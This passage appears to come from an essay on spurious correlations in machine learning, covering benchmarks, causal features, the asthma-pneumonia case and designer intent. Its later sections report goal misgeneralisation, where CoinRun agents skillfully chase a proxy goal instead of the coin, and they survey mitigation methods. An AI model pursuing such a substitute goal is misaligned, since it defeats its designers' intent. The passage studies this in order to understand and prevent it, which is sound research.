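Here $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and labels of the group on which models do worst. $M_{ERM}$ is a model trained in the ordinary way, and $M_{RW}$ is the same kind of model trained with extra weight on small groups, which discourages reliance on the correlation. A high $K$ means discouraging that reliance helps a lot. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so NICO++ seems to be hard for some other reason, and it isn't surprising that different methods do best on it. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, met none of the three requirements. Its groups hardly differed in accuracy under ordinary training.

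These checks can show that a benchmark doesn't measure what its builders intended, but not that a bird's background was the wrong feature to use, because the builders made that judgment when they divided the pictures into groups.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers comparing many models on natural shifts have often found that the models most accurate on familiar data are also the most accurate on unfamiliar data. They call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models fall close to a line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. If models often gained accuracy from features like the digits' colour, higher accuracy on familiar data should often go with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. Some researchers therefore concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

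In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) pointed out that models that do better on familiar data can do worse on unfamiliar data, and found real datasets where this happens. Researchers can easily miss this pattern if they keep only the models that do best on familiar data.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line, so they called those datasets misspecified. Three of them had identified one such condition in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal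 Representation Learning*. The unwanted correlation must reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. If the drain remains a reliable clue in a benchmark, the benchmark can't show how well a model will do on patients who don't have a drain yet.

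This is a good argument about testing algorithms, because a test of whether a method can ignore a particular correlation must include cases where that correlation misleads. But developers can't use it to decide which correlations a method should ignore. If a benchmark counts as well specified only when the suspect correlation breaks, then a correlation that holds on every available benchmark could still be a defect, and someone would need another reason to suspect it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disturb many relations at once. That would reduce the need to guess in advance which correlations to suspect, though a pandemic also disturbs relations that doctors reasonably rely on.

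Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures that an average conceals. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several datasets and recorded which unfamiliar examples each model classified correctly. They then used an algorithm to search for subsets of those examples on which models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse. The table gives the largest subsets they found where the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset was about −0.3 or lower.

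| Dataset | Unfamiliar examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Drawings of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all the unfamiliar images but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Several checks make chance an unlikely explanation, even though an algorithm that searches for bad subsets might be expected to find some. The negative correlation also appeared in models not used in the search, including some with a different type of design. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the algorithm had not simply picked out hard cases.

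It is less clear which features caused the reversal. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had one of a group of conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% overall, but that doesn't show which features the models used. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Jarvis's article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". But a correlation of −0.3 is only a weak tendency across many models, so the best model overall may still do reasonably well on such a subset.

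A correlation can hold on average across new data and still not be a legitimate feature, though some researchers argue that such a correlation isn't spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues counter with the association between gender and occupation, which may be present in nearly every dataset. A recommendation system that relies on it could do well on average everywhere and still fail the people who don't fit the pattern.

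### Data that may not be unfamiliar

It is often unclear whether test data is unfamiliar to a large model. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested models trained on images and text together, but not specifically for these tasks. On the difficult subsets, the correlation between the two accuracies was now positive, from 0.62 to 1.00 depending on the dataset. They warn against reading this as robustness. Both sets of images may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public. In either case, the test would not compare familiar data with unfamiliar data.

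Similar doubts apply to language models that answer questions. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues challenge the assumption that a good score on a new dataset reflects how a model will do in real use. They compare such scores with direct tests for shortcuts that earlier researchers had documented. Direct tests are needed because two datasets from different sources can contain the same shortcut. For instance, if the answer usually lies in the sentence that shares the most words with the question, a model that looks for shared words may score well on both datasets.

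### Keeping a feature that changes

Even a developer who expects a correlation to break doesn't have to discard the feature. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) propose using stable features to learn how the unstable ones relate to the correct label in each new environment, without any labeled examples from it.

The coloured digits show how this can work. In the reversed test set, the model first guesses each label from shape and is right 75% of the time. It then counts how often colour agrees with those guesses. Colour matches the true label 10% of the time, so the agreement is

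$$0.75\times0.10+0.25\times0.90=0.30.$$

The model can measure the 30% directly, and the training data show that shape is right 75% of the time. If $c$ is the unknown rate at which colour matches the true label, solving $0.75c+0.25(1-c)=0.30$ gives $c$ = 10%. The model can therefore reverse its prediction from colour and reach 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from shape. If colour still matches the label 90% of the time, the same calculation gives $c$ = 90%, so the model can use colour without reversing it and again reach 90% accuracy.

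The calculation works only if predictions from shape and predictions from colour err independently for a given label. The coloured digits meet this condition by construction. If untidy digits were both harder to read and more often red, the model's estimate of how reliable colour is would be wrong. The model also needs a stable feature to start from, and a feature that is stable across the training environments may not be stable elsewhere. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) describes many algorithms whose representations were invariant across the training environments but not in new ones.

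## Must a legitimate feature be causally connected to what is predicted?

To test a feature on unfamiliar data, developers first have to decide which changes it should remain predictive under. Arjovsky and colleagues decided this by asking what causes the label. A more direct approach is to count any correlation without a causal connection to the answer as a defect. This is appealing in practice because a mechanism that produces the answer should keep producing it when other conditions change.

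### Three kinds of causal connection

Researchers mean different things by a causal connection. A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, makes the differences clear.

The strictest version of this requirement is that the feature must cause the outcome being predicted, as smoking causes lung cancer. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) explains why such features should be stable. If a model has all the direct causes of an outcome as inputs, and the mechanism linking them to the outcome stays fixed, changes elsewhere in the system can't affect the relation the model has learned.

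A broader version of the requirement also accepts effects of what is predicted, such as fever when predicting pneumonia. Researchers call these features anti-causal because the model uses an effect to predict its cause. Much of medical diagnosis works this way. For example, fluid in the lungs produces the white patch on an X-ray, so a detector restricted to the causes of pneumonia could not use that patch.

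The counterfactual version asks what would happen if someone changed one aspect of the input and left everything else alone. If the correct answer would stay the same, the model's answer should too. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call the aspect $Z$ and write $X(z)$ for the input we would have seen if $Z$ had been $z$. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

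$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'.$$

One example is a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. The causal graph is *rating → text ← genre*, with a dashed line between rating and genre because the two may be associated without either causing the other. Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a review suggests a different genre but shouldn't change the predicted rating.

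The counterfactual version seems to exclude symptoms as legitimate features. If a nurse brings down a fever with paracetamol, the patient still has pneumonia, so changing the feature alone leaves the correct answer unchanged. Veitch and colleagues avoid this result because their definition only restricts how a model uses $Z$, which is information the analyst has already decided shouldn't influence the prediction. The definition doesn't help anyone choose $Z$.

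Once someone has decided that a feature such as genre shouldn't influence predictions, the direction of causation between text and label affects how to correct the model. Suppose reviewers' ratings shape what they write, and 70% of reviews of romantic comedies are favourable, compared with 30% of reviews of horror films. A perfect model would reproduce those rates. If the two genres are equally common, forcing the model to predict favourable reviews equally often for both would make it wrong on at least 20% of reviews. Instead, the model's predictions shouldn't vary with genre among reviews that have the same true rating. But when the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, requiring equal rates of positive predictions across genres can be right.

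Veitch and colleagues tested this by planting a cue in the words "the" and "a" in product reviews, then training models with a penalty for violating one of the two requirements. With the penalty that matched the causal graph, changing the cue altered only 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the mismatched penalty was 2.8%, and it reduced accuracy more. On one set of real reviews, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the aspect it was supposed to ignore.

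### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of their systems, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

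The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Asthma therefore affects the risk of death through two causal paths. It makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads to faster and more aggressive care, which makes death less likely. In the hospital records, the second effect was larger.

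Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 8% die under the usual intensive care, but 25% would die at home. Someone forecasting deaths under current practice needs

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma})=8\%,$$

whereas a doctor who is considering sending the patient home needs

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},\,do(\text{home}))=25\%.$$

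The term $do(\text{home})$ refers to an action someone takes, not a condition someone observes. A model trained on the hospital records estimates the 8%. Ranking patients with asthma below the others would be right for a forecast but dangerously wrong for deciding whom to admit.

None of the simpler tests would identify this pattern as a defect. Asthma is causally connected to survival, partly through the care it prompts, so it passes even the strictest version of the causal test. The records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and hospitals commonly sent patients with asthma to intensive care, so testing the model at another hospital would probably have confirmed the pattern. The pattern would have failed only when doctors acted on it by sending these patients home, because they would no longer receive the care that had kept them alive.

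The researchers had also trained neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, but worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

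Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They used a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857 and again treated asthma as protective. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the researchers suspected had the same explanation. They proposed either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Redrawing it requires knowledge that isn't in the records, and doctors can't ethically obtain the missing data by sending patients with asthma home to see how many die. In his slides on the case, Caruana (2017) warns that using data for purposes they weren't designed for will always be risky.

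*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) found the same difference between forecasting and acting in a case study of smoking and lung cancer. A model that used every feature predicted cancer slightly better in a second observational study, where researchers only record what people do. But a model restricted by causal knowledge did better on a randomised trial, where researchers assign the treatment. Including a collider, a common effect of two other variables, distorted the full model's estimate of the effect of smoking.

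### Is every single-word clue spurious?

Language researchers have disagreed about whether a model may use the word "amazing" as a sign that a film review is favourable. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that it may not, if the aim is to understand language. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means

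$$p(y\mid x_i)=0.5\quad\text{for every feature } x_i.$$

On one view, every simple correlation between a word and a label is spurious, even if it seems sensible, because meaning depends on how words combine. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and so wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

Gardner and colleagues also showed how easily such correlations arise. Suppose the people who collect the data discard a share $r$ of the negative examples that contain a certain word. The share of the remaining examples with that word that are positive is then

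$$\frac{1}{2-r},$$

or two-thirds if $r$ is one half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't shrink this bias, but makes even slight biases detectable. At a threshold of three standard errors, a word that appears 100 times stands out only if at least 65% of its examples are positive, while for a word that appears 10,000 times, 51.5% is enough.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) used a small artificial language to compare this criterion with the causal one. Suppose 80% of reviews of pizza are favourable and 80% of reviews of sushi are unfavourable. The word "pizza" is then informative about sentiment, but sentiment is invariant to the word, because changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review favourable.

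The reverse can happen too. Suppose a dataset contains these four sentences equally often:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Favourable |
| The pizza was disappointing | Unfavourable |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | Unfavourable |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Favourable |

Half the sentences with "delicious" are favourable, so the word alone does not predict sentiment, which satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition. Yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment.

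Eisenstein points out that real text almost never has such an exact balance, so Gardner and colleagues' condition would fail for nearly every word. He recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't affect it, such as "pizza". That correlation disappears if the next group of reviewers prefers sushi, whereas "delicious" stops predicting a positive review only if its meaning changes or people start negating it much more often. Telling the two kinds of word apart requires knowing how the text and the label are related, and Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness needs that knowledge.

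Negation is harder to classify. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi and colleagues (2022) use two measures. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that introducing the feature would produce the label where it was absent. An irrelevant word, such as "pizza" in the example above, scores low on both. The word "not" can score high on necessity, since removing it from "not good" reverses the meaning, but low on sufficiency, since adding it to "bad" doesn't make a review unfavourable. A model should ignore irrelevant words, but it would misread the sentence if it ignored "not". Joshi and colleagues define a non-spurious feature as one that is sufficient in any context, but they acknowledge that this may make every feature spurious, because context can change the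 effect of any word. In practice they accept features with low spuriousness, which requires someone to choose a threshold.

"Changing the feature alone" is ambiguous. Veitch and colleagues studied a dataset in which annotators wrote a second sentence to contradict, follow from or be neutral towards a given one. Negation words were much more common in the contradictions. Suppose an annotator contradicted "the man is sleeping" with "the man is not sleeping". If we hold the other words fixed and delete "not", the contradiction disappears, so a model's prediction should change. If we instead hold the annotator's aim fixed and rule out negation, the annotator might have written "the man is awake". That is still a contradiction, so the prediction should stay the same.

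Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that the stricter view should also treat some combinations of words as spurious, because a model that can exploit single words can exploit those combinations too. But if "not good" counts as spurious, it's hard to see where to stop before ruling out everything a model could learn from.

Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" is useful if the goal is just to classify film reviews accurately. They object to it when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their opponents could agree with both points, and much of the dispute is therefore about what the classifier is for.

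### Sixteen prediction tasks

If causal features are more stable, models restricted to them should do better on data from new sources. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests this on 16 tasks that use tables of data about people to predict outcomes such as income, voting, diabetes or death in hospital. Each task had a natural division between familiar and unfamiliar data. For income, the training data came from other parts of the United States and the unfamiliar data from New England.

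Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced the feature. A broader "arguably causal" set added features whose influence was plausible or might run in both directions. For diabetes, the causal features included education and former smoking. Obesity was arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal.

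| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models trained on every feature had the best accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, within the margin of error. Models trained on the arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as those trained on the smaller causal set. In seven tasks, models trained on only the causal features did little more than always give the most common answer.

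Using only causal features generally didn't reduce the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data. In seven tasks, models with all features lost significantly less accuracy. Models with only causal features lost less only when predicting death in hospital, because the model always gave the most common answer. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. Special methods for learning causal or invariant relations, including invariant risk minimisation, also failed to beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where the researchers could apply them.

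The comparison is uneven because a model with five features has much less information than one with 7,491. But any developer who adopted the strict criterion would face the same limitation, because few of the available features clearly cause the answer. Mistakes in sorting the features don't easily explain the result either. Nastl and Hardt removed or added features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets per task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions all came from predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where models improved without the feature recording which skill the question tested, even though that feature is plainly a cause of the answer.

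Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theoretical guarantee that a model based on all the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error when the other conditions can change by any amount. But their datasets probably lacked some of the causes, and the changes between places or groups were much milder than the worst case. They conclude that advocates of causal methods need to find real datasets where the methods succeed, and mention predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a promising candidate.

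### Replies to Nastl and Hardt

Machlanski and colleagues examined how the relation between each feature and the answer changed in three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. The relation changed most for several features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. Given these changes, the full set of features unsurprisingly did better.

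They also generated data in which the answer depended on a causal feature $x$ and on non-causal features $\mathbf r$:

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^{\top}\mathbf r+\text{noise}.$$

In training, $s$ was 1. The model with all features predicted more accurately when $s$ stayed at 1 in the test data, and the model with only $x$ did when $s$ switched to −1. If $x$ and $\mathbf r$ are independent and the noise and the term $\mathbf b^{\top}\mathbf r$ each have variance 1, the model with only $x$ has an expected squared error of 2 in both tests. The model with all features has an expected squared error of 1 when $s$ stays at 1 and 5 when it switches to −1, because it then adds a term it should subtract.

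This shows that causal features predict better if the other features reverse, but not how often real features reverse. Machlanski and colleagues infer from the large changes that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled the features or missed some hidden influence. This reasoning risks circularity, because if every unstable feature is reclassified in this way, the claim that causal relations are stable can never be refuted. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists don't expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

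*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to hidden confounding, where an unrecorded factor influences both the features and the answer. For example, whether a household receives food stamps depends partly on its state's eligibility rules. If the table omits those rules, a feature that contains information about them can improve the prediction even if it has no effect on eligibility. In a simulated example, the answer rose with a feature in every environment but fell with it when the environments were pooled. Both ordinary regression and methods designed to find invariant relations learned the wrong direction. Adding a feature that contained information about the hidden factor improved the predictions.

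### Barometers

A barometer is useful in the same way. Falling air pressure moves the needle and often precedes a storm, so the causal graph is *needle ← air pressure → storm*. Moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. A statistician would therefore call the correlation between needle and storm spurious, like the one between tides and bright nights that Bell and Wang describe, but nobody thinks a forecaster is wrong to use a barometer.

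So a legitimate feature doesn't have to cause the answer or be caused by it. Extending the causal criterion to features that share a cause with the answer would admit the barometer, but it would also admit much of what the criterion was meant to exclude. For example, the metal token on the chest X-rays shared a cause with the pneumonia label, because both depended on the hospital.

The graph is more useful for predicting when the barometer will mislead. Near sea level, air pressure falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 metres of height, so carrying a barometer up a 240-metre hill lowers the reading by about 30 hectopascals, as much as a deep storm might. Someone who has only seen the needle and the weather together in one place couldn't anticipate this, but someone who knows that the needle measures pressure and that height affects pressure can correct the reading and keep using the barometer.

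### What a causal graph can settle

Causal knowledge can settle whether a correlation is a defect when people know what they or others are going to change. If doctors will use a model to withhold treatment, any correlation that depends on that treatment is a defect for this use, however accurate it has been. People need the right causal graph to judge this, even if they disagree about which features seem relevant, and data rarely supply that graph. Bell and Wang note that a training set is a static snapshot, so developers usually can't intervene to check whether one variable causes another. When Nastl and Hardt ran algorithms that try to infer causes from data, one algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

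In other cases, people can agree on every arrow in a causal diagram and still disagree about whether a feature is legitimate. Veitch and colleagues describe enthusiastic reviewers who write longer and more detailed reviews, and the added detail makes those reviews more helpful to other customers. A model that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment has to ignore that detail, even if using it would improve predictions everywhere. A shop that wants to show customers the most helpful reviews would probably let its model use the detail, while one that wants critical reviews to have an equal chance might not. Veitch and colleagues call the choice a "problem-specific judgement" that each analyst has to make.

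## Does the designer's intention settle the question?

When people agree on the causal graph but still disagree about a feature, Veitch and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst. Many engineers would say the choice was the designer's from the start, because a defect is a departure from what somebody meant the system to do. People judge ordinary objects this way, calling a kettle broken when it doesn't heat water because its maker built it to do that. The view also explains why the background of a bird photograph can be a defect in a species classifier but a legitimate feature in a habitat classifier.

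### When does an artefact malfunction?

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two ways a manufactured object can go wrong. It dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor that sometimes fails because a few teeth are missing. It misfunctions if it does its job but also has a harmful side effect that comparable objects avoid. One of the paper's examples is a gas oven that cooked well but scorched the floor because the manufacturer had left out an adequate heat shield. Petrol cars pollute, but this isn't a misfunction as long as drivers have no comparable alternative. As clean cars become available at similar cost, the same fumes could become a misfunction.

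Floridi and colleagues treat harms like the scorching as limits on how an oven should do its job, not as part of the job. One could instead define the oven's function as cooking without damaging the kitchen, which would make the scorching an ordinary failure to do its job, but they argue that the list of harms to exclude would never end. Developers of learned models have the same difficulty, since nobody could list every metal token, chest drain and facility code that a detector should ignore.

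Software is a special case, they argue, because every copy of a program computes the same function. If a programmer meant to multiply two numbers but wrote an instruction to add them, each copy adds correctly, and the error lies in the design. A copy therefore can't dysfunction unless the hardware fails. A program as a whole can misfunction, but only in comparison with another that meets the same requirements, as when one word processor restarts after an operation that another completes normally.

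De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object that blaming every software failure on the design presupposes that programmers have "complete control" over what they make. Developers of learned models lack that control because an optimisation algorithm sets the parameters. Retrained copies of a model can also behave differently on unusual inputs, so one copy may turn out worse than the rest, a little like a faulty item from a production line. But if every copy of the pneumonia detector uses the hospital as a cue, there is no better copy for comparison, and the complaint has to be about the design.

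That complaint requires a statement of what the design should have achieved. The philosopher Raymond Turner argued in *Specification* (2011) that a description becomes a specification when people give it authority over what counts as correct. A builder whose building doesn't match the architect's plan has made a mistake, whereas if a planet doesn't follow the orbit an astronomer described, the mistake is in the description. The same words can serve as a specification or as a theory, depending on whether people correct the thing or the description when the two disagree.

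### The dataset as a specification

Floridi and colleagues illustrate an ordinary specification with a program that computes factorials. The factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of any larger whole number is that number times the factorial of the number before it. A program that adds where it should multiply returns 16 for 5 instead of 120, and anyone with the definition can see that it is wrong.

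Nobody can define pneumonia in terms of pixels, so developers use examples. According to Bell and Wang, a developer knows what the function should do, such as turn a picture of a cow into the word "cow", but has only a loose idea of how.

The labelled examples are often the only complete specification anyone has written, and the pneumonia detector met it. Like the program that adds, it correctly computed a function its makers had unknowingly asked for. A developer who replies, often rightly, that the dataset was wrong is judging it against an intention that the dataset doesn't contain.

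### Four things people call intent

The designer's intention could be any of several things. For example, a hospital might buy a network to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists read the most urgent first. The network might have learned to move an image up the list if it came from a portable scanner, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel.

| Meaning of "intent" | What it was in this case | Verdict on the scanner cue |
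|---|---|---|
| The written specification | Match radiologists' past urgency ratings with an AUC of at least 0.9 | Acceptable, because the cue raises the score |
| What the designer had in mind | A network that looks for disease in the lungs | Defect, because the scanner isn't part of the lungs |
| What the designer would say if shown the case | "Those patients really are sicker, so keep it" | Acceptable |
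| The purpose the system serves | Find seriously ill patients whom the staff have overlooked | Defect, because the staff already know about patients they can't move |

All four verdicts can be correct about the same network, so the claim "the designer didn't intend it" is incomplete unless the speaker says which intention they mean.

Each kind of intent also has its own weakness. A written specification leaves things out, and what the designer had in mind may cover only the cases they imagined. What the designer would say if asked depends on the case they are shown. The designer who approved of the scanner cue might reject it after seeing an outpatient whose unsuspected tumour had dropped to the bottom of the list. The purpose often belongs to the user instead of the designer, and Floridi and colleagues trace malfunction to gaps between the function a designer intended and the purpose a user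 experiences.

### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known experiment shows how an intention can be clear to the designers and still have no effect on what a system learns. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game and described its goal as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level". As long as the coin stays there, a player who wants the coin and a player who wants to reach the end will do the same thing.

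In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The layout varied from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

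"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes agents that keep their skills under new conditions but behave as if they were seeking a different reward. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of capability, such as getting stuck, and describes it as potentially more dangerous because a capable agent can do more damage with the wrong goal. It also tests a statistical measure of whether behaviour looks goal-directed. In a small grid world, the measure gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness both to a policy that reached the goal after it had moved and to one that went to the goal's old position. A policy that got stuck received 0.07. The measure can detect that a system has a goal, but someone still has to supply the right goal to check whether the two match.

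In CoinRun, the designers' reward function favoured the coin wherever it lay, so an agent that ran past a displaced coin failed by their own written standard. (In a reward exploit, by contrast, unwanted behaviour earns a high score.) If the designers had rewarded reaching the wall instead, the agent would have earned almost the same rewards in training and could have learned the same behaviour, but running past the coin would have been correct. Whether the behaviour counts as a defect therefore depends on a line of code that made almost no difference to the training.

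"Go to the end" was only one description of what the agent had learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

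In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. They write that this is goal misgeneralisation "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Nothing in the training had distinguished colour from shape, so even the reward function didn't settle which the agent should follow, and a designer might never have considered which mattered.

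### Making rare cases count

A little variety in training is often enough for an agent to learn to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each training level, after which the agent went to coins placed anywhere.

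Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can overlook such cases when they are rarer. They measure a policy's regret on a level $\theta$, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy $\pi$ gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

In one of their games, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one level out of 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, too little for training to correct reliably. But its regret on that one level can be as high as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use an adversary that keeps selecting the levels with the highest regret. They proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest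 possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels.

In two of their three games, ordinary training failed unless the intended goal and its substitute differed in at least about 10% of the levels. In the cheese game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. They were less reliable in a harder game with keys and chests, where one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The theorem also assumes a reliable reward for the true goal in these unusual levels. The method can therefore train a system to follow an intention that somebody has already expressed for such cases, but it can't supply one for the yellow gem.

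### Asking a person to choose

Another approach is to find the ambiguity and show it to someone. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis, which trains one network with several output heads, each giving its own answer. All the heads must fit the labelled training data. On unlabelled images from the place where the model will be used, their answers should be statistically independent. Leaving out an optional term that stops a head from giving every image the same label, the method minimises

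$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(f_i)$ is the loss of head $i$ on the labelled data, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's.

Independence works better than disagreement because a head that always contradicts another uses the same features. If the unlabelled pictures show cows and camels equally often on grass and on sand, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the landscape agree on half of them, and knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. DivDis then picks the pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow on sand, and a person labels them. The head that best matches those labels becomes the model.

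Lee and colleagues sometimes needed only one label to choose a head. In tests where the unwanted feature matched the label in every training example, DivDis with four labels from the new data did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128. But DivDis offers a choice only when several rules fit the training data about equally well. A model that used the hospital fit the pooled chest X-rays better, so DivDis might never have produced a head that ignored it.

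Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to the game CoinRun. Their agent explored levels with displaced coins, without receiving any reward there, then formed two hypotheses about what its earlier reward had been for. A person could look at a picture illustrating each hypothesis and choose the one that rewarded getting the coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
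|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Pursues the hypothesis a person chose | 71.7% |

The person's single choice helped, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues tested their company's proprietary algorithm, so other researchers can't easily tell how much the result depends on the algorithm's details.

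These methods replace a guess about what the designer would say with an actual answer. The answer is easy for the cow on sand, but for the yellow gem, the person asked may have no prior intention to report and may simply decide when asked.

### Approval after the fact

Designers sometimes welcome a pattern that nobody foresaw. For example, no engineer intended a network to tell men's eyes from women's by their blood vessels, because even ophthalmologists didn't know of the difference. If every unintended pattern were a defect, discoveries like this would be defects too. Defenders of intention therefore tend to rely on what the designer would say after seeing the pattern.

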